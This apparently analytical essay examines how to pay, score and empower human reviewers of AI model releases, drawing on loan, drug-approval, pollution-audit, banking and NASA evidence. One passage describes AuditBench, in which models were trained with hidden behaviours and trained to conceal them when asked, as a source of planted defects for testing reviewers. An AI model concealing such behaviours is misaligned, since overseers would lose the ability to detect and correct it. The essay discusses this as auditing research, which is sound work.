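| Scheme | Approves, borrower repays | Approves, borrower defaults | Declines | Approve if repayment is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
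| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

A purely selfish officer on the volume bonus would approve every file without opening it. Under the reward-and-penalty scheme, approving everything would earn him nothing, because he would gain 200 rupees on the four good loans and lose 200 on the two bad ones. To make money, he would have to tell the good loans from the bad.

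Officers approved 71 percent of loans under the baseline scheme and about 8 percentage points more on the volume bonus. The increase included many loans that had gone bad. With the penalty, they were about 11 points less likely than at baseline to approve a loan that had gone bad, although they approved nearly as many loans overall. When they had to pay 3 rupees to read each extra section of a file, the penalty also led them to buy about one more, on top of an average of four.

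The volume bonus did not clearly reduce how much officers read, but it did change their opinions. Officers also scored every file from 0 to 100 for credit quality, and the researchers reminded them that the score did not affect their pay. Even so, officers on the volume bonus gave higher scores to loans of the same quality. The increase was up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results, though the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.3. Even the larger figure is modest, but the direction matters for model review. Loans approved under the volume bonus could be worse than others and still be rated safer. Similarly, a board that sees only its reviewers' risk ratings could believe a model is safer when a bad incentive has made the ratings more favorable.

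Cole and colleagues could not tell why the scores rose. Officers might have searched less hard for warning signs, worried about how it would look to approve a loan they had scored badly, or persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were good. A company would need a different remedy for each of these causes.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI laboratories. No one lent any money, and the payments were small, averaging about one and a half times the typical officer's hourly wage. The officers also made the decision themselves, while a model reviewer usually only advises. A larger bonus might bias decisions more, but in a real job people also want to protect their reputations.

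Even officers on the volume bonus turned down about a fifth of the files, giving up 20 rupees each time. At baseline, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort read 45 percent more sections than one at the 25th, while switching to the penalty scheme raised reading by only 23 percent. If AI model reviewers are like these officers, a laboratory's choice of reviewers may matter more than how it pays them.

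### Drug approvals at the deadline

The record of drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some idea of how deadlines affect reviewers who earn no commission on approvals. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's staff, and the agency aims to finish nine out of ten reviews by a set time. Priority drugs get six months, and most others have had ten since 1997, down from twelve. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

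Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals clustered just before these deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

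Their explanation is similar to the 2 and 20 percent example. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty is quick and certain. A poor decision damages the agency's reputation slowly, if at all, and the damage is hard to measure.

Whether the rush also made drugs less safe has been disputed since March 2008, when Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported later safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of others. FDA officials challenged the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings, which are prominent safety warnings on US drug labels, but said the FDA had missed many too. His corrected analysis still found a link, although the rate for the other drugs rose to 5 percent.

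The 2012 paper re-examined the question using 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Such withdrawals are rare, so the second figure probably depends on a handful of cases. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then objected that the analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

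PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarises a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that followed about 220 new medicines for a median of nearly twelve years. Medicines approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. The effect is smaller than Carpenter found, but it is hard to dismiss as chance.

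The cause is still hard to establish. Complicated drugs take longer to review, so those still waiting at the deadline may have been riskier from the start. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by looking at dates unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

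Cohen and colleagues knew of no country that formally judged its drug regulators on year-end output. They think officials simply wanted to clear pending work before the next period began. Drugs approved in these end-of-period rushes were associated with more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening events and death, and those approved in December did not appear more novel or harder to review. Reports of side effects partly reflect how many people take a drug, which weakens this evidence. Cohen and colleagues also point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, a rushed approval could do more good than harm by getting a useful drug to patients sooner.

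It seems safe to conclude that deadlines change when reviewers approve a drug. Deadlines probably also make approvals more dangerous, but that is not settled. The December result may be more relevant to AI laboratories, because everyone at a laboratory can care about a launch date even if no law penalises missing it. Carpenter and his co-authors suspected that the damage occurs at the end of a review, when officials settle the drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. The equivalent in model review is the list of conditions on use, which a reviewer who has run out of time will probably write in a hurry.

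### What bank regulators said about reviewers' pay

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and three other US bank regulators issued *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, which covers how banks should pay people whose work affects risk. The regulators advised that bonuses for the staff who check that risk should depend mainly on how well they do their own job, for example on whether the bank follows its internal controls, and not substantially on the financial results of the units they review. They also wanted banks to pay enough to attract people who could resist colleagues trying to raise their own bonuses.

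Basing a reviewer's bonus on how well she does her job rules out the worst arrangement, in which she shares in the profits of the product she is judging. But a manager could define doing the job well as finishing every review on schedule, and the bonus would then in effect reward her for meeting the launch date. Rewarding her for being right is harder because it requires some way of finding out whether she was.

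The agencies also saw that other employees' pay can bias a review, because someone with a large bonus at stake may give the risk staff false or incomplete information. If a laboratory pays its reviewers a flat salary but gives its developers a bonus on launch day, the developers still have a reason to keep quiet about a test that worried them.

One of the agencies' remedies was to defer bonuses until risks had had time to show up, and to reduce them if things went badly. The loan-officer experiment suggests that deferral has a drawback. When officers had to pay to read more of a file, those on the reward-and-penalty scheme bought about 1.2 more sections than at baseline if their money came immediately, but about half a section fewer than at baseline if it came three months later. The delay also seemed to make the volume bonus less harmful, since the loans officers approved under that bonus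 were more profitable when payment was delayed. Deferral may therefore be better at weakening a bad incentive than at preserving a good one. It would also have to last a long time to catch defects that surface slowly. In the *JAMA* study, the median time between a medicine's approval and its first safety event was 4.2 years.

The rule about business units fits AI laboratories badly. A large bank has many units, so a reviewer of mortgage models can receive bank shares whose value depends little on mortgages. The agencies thought that rewards based only on company-wide results gave most employees little reason to take undue risks, but they made an exception for people who could materially affect the risk of the whole company. At a laboratory that earns most of its money from one family of models, the unit and the company are nearly the same, so someone reviewing the next model in that family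 probably falls under the exception.

### Whether shares make reviewers careful

People who defend giving reviewers shares usually argue that owners care about the future. A bonus paid at launch rewards a release even if the model fails a year later. But shares that a reviewer can't sell for four years lose value if a defect surfaces in the third year, so she has a reason to find it before release.

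In the earlier example, a reviewer who thought purely as a long-term shareholder would weigh delay against harm as the company does. She would therefore use the company's own threshold, which is better than 20 percent if the company bears most of the harm.

Suppose, though, that only $100 million of the $500 million falls on the company, through lost customers and legal claims, and the other $400 million falls on people who never recover it. The shareholder now compares a $10 million delay with a $100 million harm, and holds the release only if the harm is more than 10 percent likely. Owning shares has lowered the threshold from 20 percent to 10 percent, but the right threshold for everyone affected is still 2 percent. Larger fines or easier lawsuits would bring the shareholder's threshold closer to that, but only up to a point. A share price can't fall below zero, so once a disaster is bad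 enough to ruin the company, shareholders lose nothing more if it is ten times worse.

In 2010, bank regulators said that aligning employees' interests with those of shareholders was not always enough to prevent excessive risk. Deposit insurance and emergency lending protect banks, so shareholders may accept more risk than is safe. The regulators were particularly worried about unlikely events with very bad outcomes. An AI laboratory has no deposit insurance, but a model that gives real help with a biological weapon would be the same kind of risk, and most of the victims would own no shares in the company.

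Shares also don't affect everyone equally. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies thought that deferred shares might restrain senior executives but do less for junior staff, especially in large organisations. A junior reviewer who doubts that her work will ever affect the share price has little financial reason to be either careful or lenient. She might think differently in a small company with one important product. In a hypothetical case where she holds $2 million in shares and expects a release to raise their value by 5 percent, she stands to gain $100,000, which could easily be more than any launch bonus. A company that has abolished launch bonuses for its reviewers may therefore not have removed their largest incentive.

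Shares can also discourage objections, because a reviewer who would forfeit her unvested shares by leaving has a financial reason to avoid a dispute that could end in her resignation. To judge how much this might bias a laboratory's own reviewers, an outsider would need to know how much of their pay comes in shares, when they can sell them, and what they would lose by resigning over a release.

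## Judging reviewers by the quality of their reviews

Taking away a reviewer's launch bonus and shares removes two reasons to be lenient but doesn't give her a reason to be thorough. On a flat salary, she earns the same whether she tests the model hard for three weeks or spends an afternoon reading the builders' slides. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that banks tie validators' pay and performance ratings directly to the quality of their validations and to "the degree of critical, unbiased review".

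The agencies suggested judging the validation process as a whole by how full and clear the documentation is, what problems objective people have found, and what managers did about them. A bank can check all three without waiting for a model to fail, but they won't show whether the validator was right. The agencies did not explain how to measure the quality of one validator's work.

### Rare failures and blocked models

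Suppose one model in fifty has a serious defect and a reviewer is assigned ten models a year. If she approves them all without reading anything, she will be right 98 percent of the time on average. Her chance of keeping a perfect record is about 82 percent over one year (0.98¹⁰) and 36 percent over five.

It is even harder to judge a reviewer by the models she blocks. If she approves a defective model, the harm may eventually show, but if she blocks it, nobody sees what customers would have done with it, and the company can't tell a disaster she prevented from a false alarm. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe this problem for any expert whose forecasts influence a decision, since nobody can score a forecast about an option that the decision-maker did not take. A reviewer whose advice the company always follows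 could therefore cheat by predicting disaster for every doubtful model, because the company would block them all and she would never be proved wrong.

The standard solution is to leave some decisions to chance. If every model has at least a small probability of release whatever the reviewer says, the company can score her on the models it releases and weight the scores so that she scores best by reporting honestly. But as Wang and Pfeiffer point out, the decision-maker must then sometimes choose an option that the experts expect to be worse. No company should release a model that its reviewers consider dangerous just to grade the reviewers. It can keep testing a blocked model in-house, which may show whether the defect was real, though not how much harm it would have done.

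### The Gujarat pollution audits

Some of the best evidence on rewarding accuracy comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Ordinarily, the factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the factory and the state regulator.

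Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000.

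For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions, randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Ordinary arrangement | Changed arrangement |
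|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The factory pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None, and little other oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

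A back-check is a second, independent examination of a sample of the work. Here, back-checks typically took place ten days after the audit and covered the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

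Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent back-checkers to factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories as over the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the back-checkers found 59 percent over it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checkers found 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

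The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not simply come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new rules putting 39 percent of factories in the narrow band for particulate matter, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

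About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than those under the old rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28 percent fall. Capping a few very high readings at factories under the old rules reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports mattered most where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of the mildest violations.

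Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a bundle, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and audit as before. Without random assignment, factories would still choose their auditors, who would therefore want a reputation for leniency even if their work was back-checked.

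The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state. Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reports that the new rules also require a second check of auditors' work. The experiment was too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

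### What carries over to model review

A laboratory with a dozen qualified reviewers could assign them to models at random, but random assignment achieves less with only three, because the release team can get to know them all. The flat fee applies to model review mainly as a budget. Allowing eight days to review a model that needs three weeks is much like paying 24,000 rupees for an audit, since whoever sets the budget has effectively decided in advance that the reviewer will skip some of the tests.

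Back-checks may be easier for AI models than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a laboratory can save the exact version of a model the reviewer tested, along with its safeguards and settings, and have a second team repeat the attacks. But the Gujarat regulator had a fixed list of pollutants and legal limits, and nothing comparable exists for AI models. Much of a model reviewer's skill lies in deciding what to test and what the results mean. The Gujarat experiment is therefore better evidence for rewarding accurate measurement than for any way of rewarding good judgement.

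### Why counting goes wrong

If reviewers earn a bonus for findings, they can report one defect as six, or look for trivial faults instead of spending a month confirming a serious one. They also lose credit when they warn the builders early enough to fix a problem before the report is written. Counting findings, blocks or reviews completed on time is still tempting, because a manager can do it without understanding the reviews.

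Giving a reviewer a target number of models to block rewards obstruction if the target is high and leniency if it is low. The right target depends on how many of the models are unsafe, which the company is paying the reviewer to find out.

In Gujarat, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance about five times as often as those under the new rules, but completion rates would not have revealed this. In the first year, 70 percent of factories under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 74 percent under the old ones. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

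*Frontier AI Auditing* warns of the same problem, which it calls Goodhart's law. People who have to meet a target work on the number instead of what it was supposed to measure. Better measures can also be gamed, but they can make it harder to score well without doing good work.

### Back-checks

Back-checks reward a reviewer for findings that another competent person can reproduce. Repeating one review in five adds about a fifth to the total cost of reviewing. Repeating a few randomly chosen tests from every review would cost less and give each reviewer more regular feedback. With a one-in-five chance of a check, the penalty for slanting a report has to be more than five times the gain to deter a reviewer who cares only about money.

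When a second team back-checks a reviewer's work, she can most easily game the check by leaving out tests. If the team repeats only the tests in her report, she can skip a difficult attack and still get a perfect score. The second team should therefore choose some tests of its own before it reads her report.

The scoring formula can also create loopholes. In Gujarat, it averaged the differences across nine pollutants, so readings that were too high offset readings that were too low, and an auditor who made both kinds of error could appear accurate. Reviewers and back-checkers would also have a reason to go easy on each other if they swapped roles every few months.

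### Planted defects

A company can judge a reviewer without waiting for rare failures by planting a defect in a model and seeing whether the reviewer finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that argues for a contract of this kind, in which the employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Such a contract rewards reviewers for actually searching, and the company knows in advance that the defect is there.

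AI researchers have already built suitable test models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. They used the models to test an AI agent and its tools, not human reviewers. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and was counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access and 58 percent with the best tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the target to continue.

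With that tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A reviewer's score would similarly depend on both her skill and the method used to plant the defect. She might learn to recognise traces of the planting, which a defect that arose by accident in training would not have.

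Planted defects are also expensive, because someone has to train the model and the reviewer may spend weeks on something the company never meant to release. If she suspects a test, she may search harder than usual. Once reviewers have discussed what the defect was, the company needs a new one. It could save money by using old models whose defects were discovered after release, much as the Indian loan-officer experiment used loans with known outcomes, but experienced reviewers would probably remember the famous cases.

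### Comparison with later incidents

The company can also compare a review with what happened after release. This rewards a reviewer for anticipating the defects that matter in real use, and requires little beyond a reliable record of incidents. But it is slow, and it only works for models that the company released.

Reviewers can protect themselves with a warning like "misuse remains possible", which covers almost anything, and the release team can blame the user. Someone outside both groups should therefore determine whether the original report identified the defect and how likely the reviewer said it was.

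Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The judgements of the agency's internal surveillance team were more accurate than those of its more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two sets of judgements predicted later downgrades. A laboratory might likewise get an early warning from persistent disagreement between two review teams.

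An override, in which a senior manager releases a model despite a reviewer's objection, is especially informative because the company sees what happens to a model the reviewer would have stopped. For the similar case of bank staff overruling a model's output, the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to record the reasons and track how well those decisions worked out. Overruled objections aren't a representative sample of all objections, though, since managers presumably overrule the ones they find weakest.

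A single incident is weak evidence of a reviewer's quality, because whether a review catches a problem depends on luck as well as care. The agencies likewise said that models should be back-tested on many forecasts instead of one. They recommended adding early-warning measures where results take years to arrive. A laboratory could track how many ways around its safeguards outsiders find in the first month.

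### Scored forecasts

A reviewer can also state the probability that a specific claim will prove true and receive a penalty based on the squared error, a method that G. W. Brier described for weather forecasts in 1950:

penalty = (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defect turns out to be real and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she believes that a defect is 30 percent likely. Her average penalty, by her own estimate, is then:

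report 30%: 0.3 × 0.70² + 0.7 × 0.30² = 0.21

report 5%: 0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.2725

Lowering the figure to 5 percent raises her average penalty by 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 by which she moved it. Exaggerating it to 60 percent raises the penalty to 0.30. She does best by reporting what she believes, so the score discourages both leniency and false alarms.

This shows only over many forecasts. On a single forecast like this one, there is a 70 percent chance that the defect isn't real, in which case the reviewer who said 5 percent scores better. Even after ten independent forecasts of this kind, she would be ahead of an honest colleague about 15 percent of the time.

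The score also does little to offset a large incentive to ship. If the reviewer could raise the value of her shares by $100,000 by shading her forecast to secure a release, the company would have to set the penalty at $1.6 million per point to cancel the gain (0.0625 × $1.6 million = $100,000). Scoring forecasts can probably correct a habit of politeness, but it can't make up for a badly designed pay package.

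A quadratic penalty also does little to discourage reviewers from misreporting small probabilities. A reviewer who believes a catastrophe is 2 percent likely but reports zero adds only 0.0004 to her average penalty, even though a 2 percent risk may justify stopping a release. A logarithmic penalty is harsher because, when an event happens, the penalty grows without limit as the probability she gave it approaches zero.

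Penalizing reviewers for wrong claims works only when somebody can later check the claims. A reviewer can be judged on "Outside testers will defeat this safeguard within thirty days of release", but not on "This model could help a determined group build a weapon", because nobody may ever find out whether that is true. The checking takes a modest amount of work, mostly writing precise questions and settling the answers. Someone other than the reviewer should write the questions, because the reviewer will choose easy ones.

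Wang and Pfeiffer offer a way to score forecasts about blocked models too. The expert predicts separate evidence that will be available whatever the decision. A reviewer might forecast whether a second team will find a way past the safeguards, and the company can score her even if it never releases the model. This works only if the second team's result is related to the truth and the reviewer and the team don't collude. But the reviewer is predicting what the team will find, so she loses nothing by dismissing a defect that she expects it to miss.

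### Ratings by people outside the release team

Internal auditors, reviewers of other models or outside specialists can read a review and grade its reasoning. This can reward sound judgement on questions that may never have a clear answer. Grading takes many hours from people with scarce skills, who need access to confidential evidence.

Raters can mistake a polished report for a thorough one, and colleagues who rate each other may trade favours. Raters should therefore see the underlying evidence as well as the report, but not the reviewer's name. They also should not know what happened after release, because hindsight makes a missed defect look obvious.

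*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That measure needs a correction for chance agreement. If two reviewers ignore the evidence and each approve 95 percent of models at random, they will agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Reviewers who trained together may also agree because they overlook the same problems.

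### What laboratories and evaluators have published

No AI laboratory or outside evaluator appears to have published measures like these for its own human reviewers in 2025 or 2026. *AuditBench*, whose authors include Anthropic staff, comes closest, but it scores an AI agent and its tools.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, co-written by people from the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and suggests having a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. These proposals concern outside auditors, but a laboratory could score its own reviewers without a new institution by recording a few dated forecasts with each review and having someone outside the release team check them a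 year later.

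## Authority: advice, escalation, veto and restriction of use

Even a reviewer with an excellent record can't stop a release if her role is only to advise. What she can do when the release team disagrees with her depends on her formal authority, which companies often describe loosely. "Sign-off" can mean that she must agree to a launch or only that she must see the paperwork.

### After the reviewer says no

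| Authority | What happens when she objects | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The decision-maker hears the objection and may release anyway | Nobody has to answer her |
| Right to escalate | She can take the dispute above the release team | The launch happens before anyone hears the appeal |
| Sign-off that an executive can override | The release waits until she agrees or a named executive overrules her | Overruling her becomes routine |
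| Sign-off that only the board can override | The release waits until she agrees or the board overrules her | She and the release team bargain in private |
| Power to restrict or withdraw | She can limit or switch off a model already in use | Customers have come to depend on it |

A reviewer's advice can make a bad release easier to approve, because the decision-maker can truthfully say that they consulted an expert. A right to escalate puts the objection before someone new, such as the board, but an appeal can't prevent a launch that happens before the board hears it, so it matters a great deal whether the launch has to wait.

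A sign-off that an executive can override and one that only the board can override are both vetoes, because the release team can't overrule the reviewer itself. If the executive who promised the launch can override the reviewer, he probably will. If only the board can, the release team has a strong reason to negotiate with the reviewer first, perhaps by offering a smaller launch if she drops a finding. That may be a sensible outcome, but the board never learns about the dropped finding.

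A reviewer who can restrict a model in use can act on defects that appear only after launch, for example by reducing the number of users or turning off one feature. Withdrawing the model is harder, because by then other companies may have built products on it. If the laboratory has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can withdraw it, because anyone may have a copy.

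In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC split authority over models between validators, who could escalate a finding, and control staff, who managed the validation process and could restrict a model's use. If a model's faults were too severe to fix within its basic design, the bank was supposed to reject it.

### Silence, scope and exceptions

How much power a veto gives a reviewer depends largely on what happens when she is late. If a release goes ahead unless she objects by a certain date, the company can weaken her veto by giving her too much work, without ever overruling her. If the release can't go ahead without her answer, she can block it by doing nothing, without explaining why. The second rule is safer, but it should include a deadline for her to approve, refuse or list the evidence she still needs. Her time should start only when she has the model and the test logs,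 so that the release team can't use up most of it by handing them over late.

A veto over "major releases" gives reviewers little power if the release team decides which releases are major. The 2011 guidance made the people who owned a model responsible for promptly identifying new or changed ones. As a check on them, it called for someone else to keep a list of every model in the firm and for internal auditors to check that the list was complete.

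The same problem has come up with nuclear reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent body created by law, advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor hazards. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC announced a rule that concentrates the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. An executive order sets tight licensing deadlines for the NRC. The committee's chairman supported the change, and it may well be a good use of scarce experts. But if the people facing the deadlines decide which reactors are truly novel, the committee's independence offers less protection than it used to.

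The 2011 guidance gave control staff the authority to grant temporary exceptions, so a business unit could not grant itself one. It also called for a bank's list of models to show every exception and restriction, and how long each model was expected to remain valid. The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2026 replacement no longer mentions a deadline for finishing a postponed validation. An exception without an end date tends to last until someone objects, and objecting gets harder as more customers rely on the model. A laboratory could end access to the model automatically when the exception expires, so that the release team has to ask for more time.

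Overrides should be recorded. Otherwise, the board can't later find out how often an executive overrules reviewers. The record should contain the objection in the reviewer's own words, the executive's reasons and any conditions he set, and it should go to someone who doesn't report to him.

Finally, a laboratory can build the reviewer's approval into its release software, which would block a model's release to customers until she had approved that exact version. The software could identify the version by its hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It would also have to check the safeguards, because removing a filter can make a model more dangerous without changing the model's files. Engineers will need a way to bypass the software in an emergency, so the laboratory should log each bypass and alert the reviewer. These controls don't help if the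 reviewer has only eight days to do three weeks' work and approves the model because everyone is waiting.

### A bank where risk managers had the last word

Banks routinely let risk managers veto individual loans. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) measured the effect of this veto using 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. Risk managers earned a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many loans went bad.

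The bank's software gave each application a rating from 1 (best) to 12, using facts such as income and credit history, and calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves. The riskier ones, about 11 percent of the total, went to a risk manager, who read the file without ever speaking to the borrower and usually gave a final decision within a day or two.

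Risk managers saw the worse applications, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Berg instead used the sharp cutoff between the groups and a change the bank made to it. Until April 2009, only loans for more than the property's value needed a risk manager. From May 2009, weaker-rated applications for somewhat smaller loans needed one too. Berg compared defaults on the newly covered kinds of loan before and after the change, and subtracted the change in defaults on loans whose treatment had stayed the same. By this measure, the odds that such a loan would default within two years fell by almost 60 percent.

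Berg also compared loans rated just on either side of the new cutoff. Loan officers could approve loans rated 5 on their own, while those rated 6 involved a risk manager. Among loans for 90 to 100 percent of the property's value, 4.36 percent of those rated 5 defaulted, compared with 2.54 percent of those rated 6, even though a 6 is meant to indicate higher risk. After allowing for the underlying trend in risk, he estimated that a risk manager's involvement cut the odds of default by about two-thirds.

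Risk managers achieved this while accepting about 80 percent of the applications they saw. Suppose 5 percent of the loans would have defaulted if the bank had made them all, and the risk managers got this down to 2.5 percent purely by rejecting the worst fifth. The rejected loans must then have had a default rate of 15 percent:

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%

The bank earned a margin of roughly one percentage point a year, so it would very probably have lost money on them.

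The effect was about the same whether or not the loan officer was experienced, which makes it less likely that risk managers were just better judges. Berg attributes the effect to their different incentives. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared them with the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, because the advocate's presence was enough to make the proposers behave. In 2011, bank regulators proposed to recognise influence by looking for models that a bank had changed because of validation. The devil's advocate example complicates this approach, because a strong reviewer may leave few refusals on record if the release team fixes defects before she sees them. An outsider would have to look for those earlier changes as well.

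The study's main weakness as evidence for AI laboratories is that it compares a veto with no review at all. It includes no case in which risk managers advised and loan officers decided, so it can't rule out that advice alone would have achieved some of the same result. Mortgages are also numerous and alike, and refusing one costs a bank very little, whereas a laboratory may have only a few important releases in a year.

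### Nuclear plants and the space shuttle

Engineers have tried to write a reviewer's authority into binding rules. Since 1970 US nuclear regulators have required quality assurance for the safety equipment in nuclear plants, under 10 CFR 50, Appendix B. Its central requirement, quoted in slides from the NRC (2009), is that quality staff have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must also have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

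That passage doesn't mention stopping anything, but the wording of a nuclear quality standard published by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, requires quality staff to be able to ensure that further installation or use of a defective item is controlled until someone has properly dealt with the defect.

Appendix B did not prevent serious quality failures at several plants under construction, and Congress asked for an explanation. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984) mainly blamed utility managers who had failed to keep control of their projects, partly through inexperience. Essential information weakened as it passed from the working level to top management. The NRC had concentrated on "form and paper" at the expense of finished work. It had also been slower to act on faults in unfinished plants because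 they posed no immediate danger to the public. A defect in an unreleased AI model can likewise seem less urgent because the model is not yet harming anyone, even though the defect is easiest to fix at that stage.

NASA tried a stronger arrangement after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the accident to the shuttle programme's history and culture as well as to the foam. It recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over the programme's technical requirements and any waivers to them. A waiver lets a shuttle fly without meeting a requirement, so whoever grants waivers in effect decides how strict the requirements are.

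NASA's chief engineer, Rex Geveden, received this authority and, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), had delegated parts of it to 44 specialists by May 2005. Before the accident, an engineer's concern had to pass through the management of a NASA centre and then a headquarters directorate. Under the new system, even the least influential employee could reach Geveden with at most two complaints.

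NASA soon moved the authority into its existing engineering departments, after a new administrator arrived and the shuttle made its first return flight in mid-2005. This brought the specialists closer to the work but also to the managers they might have to refuse.

The new system was tested publicly in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery's safe return in July doesn't prove Griffin was right, since a serious risk usually does no harm on any one flight. But both objections were on record, and everyone knew that Griffin had decided to accept the risk.

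### The case for a veto, premise by premise

The argument for giving a model reviewer a veto has five premises:

1. Some releases could cause serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Decision-makers will sometimes approve such a release, because they feel the cost of delay more than the harm.
3. A reviewer can recognise many of these releases and is less biased.
4. Her advice alone would often fail to stop them.
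5. The harm she prevents is worth more than the delays she causes.

The first premise is true of published weights and of a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, but not of many ordinary defects. If a chatbot is rude to customers, for example, the company can fix it the next day.

Launch bonuses, shares and deadlines are likely to push executives toward deployment, although some executives are more cautious than their reviewers. How much a veto helps depends on the reviewer. If she holds the same shares as the executive and knows less about the model, the veto only gives a second biased person a say.

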